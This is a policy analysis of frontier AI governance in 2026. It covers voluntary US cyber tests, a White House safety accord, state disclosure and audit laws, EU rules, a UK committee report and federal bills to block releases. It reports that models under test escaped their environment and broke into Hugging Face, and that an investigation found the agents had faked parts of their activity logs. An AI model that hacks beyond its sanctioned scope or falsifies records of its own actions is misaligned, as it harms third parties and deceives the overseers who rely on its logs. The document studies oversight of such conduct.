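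Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that White House officials completed the framework by its August deadline and began discussing what to do next. Outsiders have little information with which to judge the framework. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and IAPS, an AI policy think tank, considered the choice of covered models one of the main questions for implementation. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check how the NSA made that choice.

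Some lawyers doubt that the framework is as optional as it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) has the subtitle "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". A company hoping to sell to federal agencies might hesitate to refuse the NSA. If so, the framework constrains companies more than its text requires, but less predictably, since the pressure would depend on how much a company needs the government's goodwill.

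The events of July exposed a different gap. The NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, but nothing in the order deals with whether a developer's test environment can contain the model during testing. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face after Trump signed the order and before the agencies finished the framework, but even a finished framework would not have required anyone to inspect how OpenAI contained its models. The order does tell the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction is aimed at criminals, and it is far from clear that it would apply to a developer whose model got out of a test by mistake.

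### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September deals with models that break into systems on their own. The press uses two names for it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. Duball and an agency report in the Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same document, since the date, the signatories and the four layers of checks are the same.

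Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon, which has its own safety framework, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft. In about a page of text, the signatories agree that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. The words "must" and "mandates" in the Free Press Journal's report are the journalists' own.

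| Layer | What a company should do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and what result should make it stop |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that problems get fixed | Who is on the team and whom it can overrule |
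| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Whom to hire and how much to show them |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

On paper, the accord improves on several existing frameworks. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so a company that kept to it would have to watch what its models do during tests, which Google's cyber threshold alone does not require. The second layer resembles the internal audit function that Stelling and colleagues found missing from most frameworks. Within a year or so, outsiders should be able to check whether each signatory has hired an auditor and set up a board committee, which makes the accord easier to verify than most promises in the field. They will find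 it much harder to tell whether the auditors see enough to be useful.

The accord carries no penalty, and the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that when people misuse AI, "we are going to nab them", naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the enforcers. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and might arguably have acted against a company that broke a public safety promise. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but did not say who would sit on it.

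The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in laws or regulations, but that they were committing to the measures either way. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If those meetings produce a detailed standard, legislators could later adopt it instead of guessing at the right tests. That would answer one of the strongest objections to early legislation.

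### What the critics and defenders say

The day after the signing, Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the idea that self-policing could work. He argued that the harm can be reduced only through robust liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, "whose costs are borne by the American people". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is more sympathetic to the accord but argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

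Zephyr Teachout attacked the industry's wider programme three days before the signing. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that companies warn of catastrophe and then ask for remedies that "untether AI regulation from the law", such as immunity from rules against collusion, a special regulator for AI alone and an end to state laws. The accord grants none of these, but it brings competitors together to write their own standards while the federal government continues to oppose binding ones, so her suspicion has some basis.

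On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded internal warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, OpenAI had the expertise that the case for voluntary safeguards relies on but did not act on it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll measures public trust and is weak evidence of how good the safeguards are, but it bears on the claim that reputation keeps companies careful, since companies with such a poor reputation were still growing fast. The Straits Times notes that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That does not discredit the accord's terms, but it is a reason to want someone other than the White House to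 enforce them.

Huang answered that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust by being safe. Zuckerberg likewise presented the audits as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). This reputation argument is plausible over years but weaker over the weeks before a release, when a company that skips a check gains time at once and may never face consequences. Cato was more favorable than the critics. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered.

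Defenders of the accord disagree about its purpose. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as declaring the job done. Calling the accord a start concedes a good deal to the critics, because it defends voluntary safeguards as a step toward firmer measures. The companies took a similar position in July 2023, when they said they intended their promises to the Biden White House to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress still had not passed such rules when the six companies signed the accord more than three years later.

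## The case for making disclosure and outside audits a legal duty

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws, without waiting for Congress, that let developers keep writing their own safety frameworks but require them to publish the frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require the largest companies to hire an outside auditor every year. Supporters of such laws mostly agree with supporters of voluntary self-regulation that legislators cannot yet name the right tests, but the two sides disagree about who should check the companies' work.

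### The argument for compulsory checks

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and now writes for Brookings, a Washington think tank. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) argues that AI labs must be made to take decisions in the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he argues that the White House accord falls short because it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He wrote of the administration's wider AI policy that "power does not regulate itself." In a 2024 Brookings article, he and a co-author started from the duty of care, an old common-law principle that whoever provides a good or service must anticipate and reduce the harm it may cause. They wanted the government to act "less as a dictator of practices" and more as an overseer of safety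 standards.

Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, published *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* with the Council in September 2026. He complains that the White House has disclosed so little about its voluntary cyber tests that Congress, US allies and the labs themselves struggle to judge how rigorous or fair the tests are. Shortly before the article appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish their findings with few redactions. Nguyen welcomes this but wants Congress to back these promises with a self-regulatory organisation that has the authority to certify and fund evaluators, set rules and enforce them.

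One model is FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier lab except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which could be a starting point for a similar body. The Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government supervision. Adding these would also require companies to agree on common rules instead of each writing its own.

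The need for better evidence is perhaps the argument most likely to persuade people who distrust regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench useless rules, and one that waits may leave society exposed. A disclosure law eases this dilemma by producing the information needed to write a better law later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also supports mandated transparency, calling it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

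*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which gave the "trust but verify" approach its name, warned that transparency alone was not enough. It cited the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding of the evidence for years.

### What the laws require

| Law | Who it covers | What developers disclose | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
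| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
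| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each annual audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add others | A framework and a report on each model, mainly to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

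The California, New York and Illinois laws are near copies of one another. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), named after the Illinois law, finds that Illinois legislators mostly took the tougher version where the other two states differed. All three laws address "catastrophic risk", the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight can count.

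California's law also requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer secures unreleased model weights and governs internal use, and the developer must review the framework every year, according to the National Law Review. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which may prove important because employees see records that outsiders do not.

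The state laws decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to measure, but it tracks a model's cost better than its danger. A developer that learned to train a strong hacking model with less computation could fall outside all three laws. The EU also starts from a computation threshold, set ten times lower, but the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

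European law also goes further in other ways. Signing the code of practice is voluntary and gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that a signatory must finish a full assessment of systemic risk two weeks before putting a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if the company itself finds the risk acceptable. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that neither the Act nor the code specifies how much a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

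California's and Europe's laws differ more in their fines than in the duties they impose. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, California's threshold for a large developer, the state's $1 million fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, and the European maximum is $15 million. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the California fine is still $1 million, while the European maximum is $600 million. A company of that size could treat the California fine as a minor expense.

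There is little enforcement so far to learn from. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models for only four months. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. At a hearing in August, seven months after California's law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

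### Incident reports and the July break-in

The basic case for compulsory incident reporting is that a company whose product can injure outsiders may prefer to keep near misses quiet, and a government that never hears of them will learn about the danger only from disasters. This applies with some force to AI, where the companies know much more than anyone else. Yet when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

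Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how this could happen. The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. The first three all need actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model.

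The fourth requires no injury. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in July, so only the fourth definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since the public did not yet know whether the models had hidden anything. In late August, the research non-profit METR, which OpenAI had admitted for an investigation of limited scope, reported that the AI agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state official had spoken before that report, on 10 August. The condition about catastrophic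 risk is still the hardest to meet, but the state's conclusion looks less secure than it did at the hearing.

A reporting rule should not require so much argument over whether an incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk without the information a report would supply. They would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, or that expose a safety or security failure, even if no one was harmed. They most want reports on unreleased models, which developers may run with fewer safeguards than public versions.

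Even a report under the existing laws would have given the state very little information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Investigators of the July break-in would have wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how OpenAI noticed the attack and how long it took to stop it. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and adjust the list of reportable events as they learn.

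Wider reporting could distract a company from stopping an attack in progress, and a regulator that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full account afterwards, with periodic summaries for lesser events. They also warn that if only a formal risk assessment can trigger a report, a company has a reason to skip the assessment. The law would therefore also have to require a minimum of testing.

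The European code is broader on paper, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is injured. But CMS notes that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that leaves its test environment without its developer's permission.

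### Auditors, evaluators and who pays them

The audits in the Illinois law differ from evaluations, though people often use the two words interchangeably. An evaluator tests the model, for instance by switching off its safeguards and seeing whether it can take over a simulated network, while an auditor checks whether the company did what its framework and the statute required. An Illinois auditor must report and explain any material departures from those requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

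A developer could therefore pass its audit with an extremely dangerous model, as long as it ran the tests it had promised and followed its own procedures. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. Such an audit can still be useful. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a model's own actions before large-scale internal use. An auditor with access to the company's records before July could have asked which safeguards OpenAI had applied to the models under test and who had approved them, which an evaluator measuring hacking skill would have had no reason to ask.

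The developer pays the auditor, as companies pay the accountants who check their books. The Illinois text includes rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must disclose any conflicts among its own staff. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no notes away.

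These rules let the developer choose its auditor. An audit firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed, and few people are qualified to do the work. Nguyen adds that AI companies have often paid the same reviewers for testing services and hired away their staff with better pay and equity. He proposes that the companies disclose how they fund outside reviewers and on what terms, and that they finance an independent non-profit grantmaker to pay the evaluators. Outside experts also take jobs at AI companies; one of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. That is no evidence that either of them skewed the report's conclusions, but such moves may reasonably make the public want to know the terms on which reviewers work.

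An auditor's independence also depends on who decides what the audit covers and what gets published. OpenAI chose to admit METR and set the limits of its investigation, whereas the Illinois law fixes the subject of the audit in advance. Under that law, the developer then publishes a summary and a copy of the auditor's report, which it redacts itself. DLA Piper finds no provision explicitly entitling the state to the unredacted version. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, since the developer has to keep a copy, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redactions hid a violation.

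### What a duty to keep one's own promises can achieve

Most awkwardly, these laws let each developer write the rules it must obey. California's SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, such as thresholds, mitigations and internal use, but leaves the content to the company. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* summarizes the duty as developing one's own plan and committing to it. For example, SB 53 would not have made Google's cyber threshold apply to internal tests, because Google decides what happens when a model reaches that threshold.

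Such a duty may reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises to shut down any test within an hour of a model reaching the open internet, and another promises to respond "as appropriate". If both take two days, the first has broken the law, while the second can argue that it has not. A careful lawyer would advise the first company to make its promise less specific. Most published frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, but the law gave companies a new reason to keep them that way.

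An early sign of the problem came in February 2026, when critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, as saying that OpenAI seemed to be calling its own criteria ambiguous. Calvin is an opponent in this dispute, and OpenAI's wording may have been unclear. But a company should not benefit from drafting an unclear rule, and California's SB 53 does little to prevent that. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

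A second complaint shows the law working better. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its Astra models. Vague promises about how much risk is acceptable are hard to enforce, but a promise to publish something by a certain time is fairly easy to enforce because anyone can check whether the document is missing.

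Defenders of disclosure laws reply that the laws do not rely on the fine alone. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies reveal enough for others to judge which ones are good. Once frameworks are public, journalists, insurers and customers can compare them and press a developer with an obviously weaker one to explain why. Illinois also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A published commitment may also help an injured party, because a court can ask why a company failed to take a precaution it had described as necessary.

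This reply is plausible and has some support. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, by August 2026 was calling for a tougher version. Public embarrassment probably contributed to the change, but it came from disclosures that SB 53 apparently did not require. The California Legislature exempted incident reports filed under the law from the state's public records act, so the public may never see the documents that would put the most pressure on a developer. Publicity also did not stop Anthropic from adopting a safety policy with no threshold for cyber capabilities six months after the law took effect. A developer may keep a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI does, so the law's effect could show up there instead. Nobody has yet shown that compulsory disclosure makes frameworks stricter, which is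 unsurprising with one of the three state laws in force for less than a year.

### Attempts to strengthen and override the state laws

California considered a tougher law before it passed SB 53. In 2024 the legislature approved SB 1047, which required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the July break-in. His claim cannot be verified, and he was running for Congress partly on the issue, but compulsory audits would at least have given outsiders a right to examine OpenAI's practices beforehand. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but the final RAISE Act left it out.

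The veto looks less final since the summer. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed two laws that lay the groundwork for audits but do not yet require developers to undergo them. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The registry could help with the problem of auditors who are too friendly to developers, if the state is willing to remove them from it.

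On 18 November the state published a set of recommendations that go beyond disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan for the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. With baseline standards, a developer could no longer satisfy the law with vague promises that commit it to little. The recommendations are not law, and they are less cautious about choosing the right tests than SB 53, whose caution on this point made it acceptable to its opponents.

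The Trump administration has sought to override state AI laws and in March 2026 urged Congress to set a uniform national standard, as a paper from the Hoover Institution recounts. A single standard would save safety staff the time of complying with fifty different reporting rules, though so far the states have mostly copied each other. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed the result as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois would also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law on incident reporting if that law required comparable audits. If Congress instead copied SB 53 and overrode the states, Illinois would lose its audit requirement, possibly before auditors started work in 2028.

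## The case for government testing and the power to stop a release

The state disclosure laws still let a developer release any model, as long as it follows its own published rules. People who find this too weak want a public body to examine the most capable models before release and have the power to block them. The idea predates the events of July 2026. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a programme run by the Department of Energy. Congress did not pass it, but by December 2026 members of Congress had drafted three more proposals that included a power to block models, and a House of Commons committee had identified the lack of such a power as a gap in British law.

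### Who may accept a risk on the public's behalf

One safety argument is that a developer that judges its own model profits from a favourable answer, and that delay is expensive when a rival is about to release. *After Mythos*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praises Anthropic for withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but points out that almost nothing would make the next developer do the same. It argues that the release of a dangerous model should not depend on a developer's "unilateral judgment". Before release, the developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that sets out its claims about the model's safety, the evidence for them, and the remaining assumptions and doubts. Google already uses safety cases but judges them itself.

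Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said, "We cannot just leave this to the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). He compared compulsory testing with the safety rules for drugs and cars, but American law treats the two differently. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A carmaker certifies its own cars against federal standards, and the government can order a recall if they turn out to be unsafe. Recalls work because the manufacturer can find the cars. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although that would not undo an attack already carried out with it. It cannot withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, so the case for requiring approval before release is stronger for those models.

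The argument from legitimacy would apply even to a developer that tested its models perfectly. Suppose a company expects an early release to bring it and its customers $1 billion in benefits, and sees a 1% chance that the model will help someone attack hospitals and cause $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the release passes a simple cost-benefit test. Better testing might change the estimated chance to 0.5% or 3%, but it could not determine whether it is fair to impose that risk on patients who will never use the model. That is a political decision, and on this view the company's directors have no authority to make it for everyone else.

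*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Similarly, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for a law that would empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. ARI (2026) published the letter.

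The two arguments support different institutions. If safety were all that mattered, private evaluators with enough authority could do the job, and the government would have no claim to the role unless it could perform it well. The legitimacy argument requires an accountable body to decide how much risk is acceptable, but that body can hire others to run the tests. Ministers, for example, can decide how safe nuclear reactors must be without understanding them better than the engineers do.

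The government's power over releases must also be legitimate. The NSA keeps the benchmark under Trump's June order classified, so voters cannot debate the threshold. An official who approves or blocks models case by case, without a published standard, has a better claim than a company's board to speak for the public, but perhaps only slightly. Another objection is that companies can impose many risks without prior permission, and most software needs no licence. The usual answer is that a model able to attack critical systems could do far greater harm, which would be harder to reverse. That is a good reason to require approval for the few models with that ability, but not for every model.

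### Ten gaps in British law

Britain's AISI is one of the world's most respected government testers of AI models, but no law obliges anyone to cooperate with it, so its access to models depends on developers' agreement. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October the business committee began its own inquiry. It heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

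The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published its report on 18 November. It found that Britain lacks, or has too little of:

1. definitions of the harms and levels of risk that are acceptable;
2. statutory powers to gain access to models;
3. independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. controls on training and internal use, including enforceable containment;
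5. evidence of safety before release;
6. compulsory incident reporting;
7. powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
8. safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. liability and redress;
10. protection for whistleblowers.

American state laws already deal with some of these measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblowers. The powers to access models and to halt them go further, and neither is much use alone. If AISI had a right to test every model but nobody could halt one, it could find a serious danger but only warn the developer, which is roughly its position now. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and company assessments of a model differ. A minister who could halt a model but had no definition of acceptable risk would have to improvise, and a developer could reasonably complain that it could not know the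 rules beforehand.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem for Britain because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. The committee worries in particular about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. A British order could keep a model off the British market but could not stop someone abroad from downloading it and using it against a British hospital. The legitimacy argument has the same limit, because the US government is no more accountable to British patients than a company in San Francisco is.

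Partly for this reason, the committee would supplement the power to halt a release with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. As a select committee, it can only recommend these measures. In September another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had pressed the government to act, complaining in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI in Britain.

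### What the American bills would compel

Warner's first bill of 2026, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would let the government inspect a model before its release but not block the release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The fine for failing to comply would be at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that minimum would be negligible, at about 0.2% of daily revenue. The NSA could offer guidance on what it found but could not make the developer follow it, according to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding.

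Warner then promoted a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. According to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the SANDBOX Act, objected.

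The three proposals that followed would each let the government block a dangerous model. Under the shared design described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator inside the Commerce Department would oversee a programme of evaluations. The table compares the three proposals with Warner's July bill.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who tests the model | Power to block | Status on 4 December 2026 |
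|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Planned release of a model with certain capabilities | NSA | None | Introduced in the Senate in July |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Mainly the largest developers and most advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Planned release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Yes; no release without approval | New Senate bill |
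| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Planned internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Yes; the Commerce Secretary can refuse a release, and can issue emergency orders | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act is closest to the way America regulates drugs. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. It includes a power to block releases but no binding standards, which could leave much to the regulator's discretion. Its reporting rules are stronger than the states' on one important point. The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. A commentary on that text, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reads it as also covering any loss of control of a model, whatever the damage. On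 that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials decided it did not have to report under SB 53.

The power to stop a release would not by itself have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, in large part because its oversight would extend inside the company. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer deployed it, even internally. Because they would work on the premises, they might see how well the developer had isolated its tests. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

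The draft would also allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. That is a much larger power than stopping one release, and the case for it depends on how fast AI will improve itself as well as on what current models can do to a network.

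The draft's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. If the trend that AISI estimated in February continued, the length of cyber tasks that models can handle would grow about fourteenfold in that time. Actual growth could be much faster or slower, but a standard written for today's models would probably be out of date before it took effect. The regulator would therefore need the power to revise it quickly.

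None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that combined a blocking power and a duty of care with an override of state AI laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling". They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the text on 2 December. The act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Maloy. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, and the president could veto them.

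The comparison so far assumes that the federal government does not intervene in releases, which may no longer be true. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and they report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "haphazard responses" to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards for judging them (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators are political opponents of the president, but their complaint changes the argument about state power. Cato's writers fear that officials could use a blocking power to punish companies they dislike. Officials can already do that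 through informal pressure, which leaves a company no clear decision to challenge in court. A statute with published standards and a right of appeal could restrain them, although it would also make a decision to block a release much easier to enforce.

### How sure the government must be

Laws that allow the government to block a model's release can have opposite results depending on who bears the burden of proof. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until its developer gets approval, so unresolved doubts about its safety can keep it from being released. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that puts the burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion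 in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom developers may pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

The word "imminent" could exclude most of the cases that worry people. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that the model can take over a fairly well-protected network when nobody is defending it. It does not show that anyone is about to use the model to do $1 billion of damage, and it is hard to imagine a pre-release test that could show this. A regulator might therefore know that a model was capable of enormous harm and still lack the evidence to stop its release. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably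 makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies".

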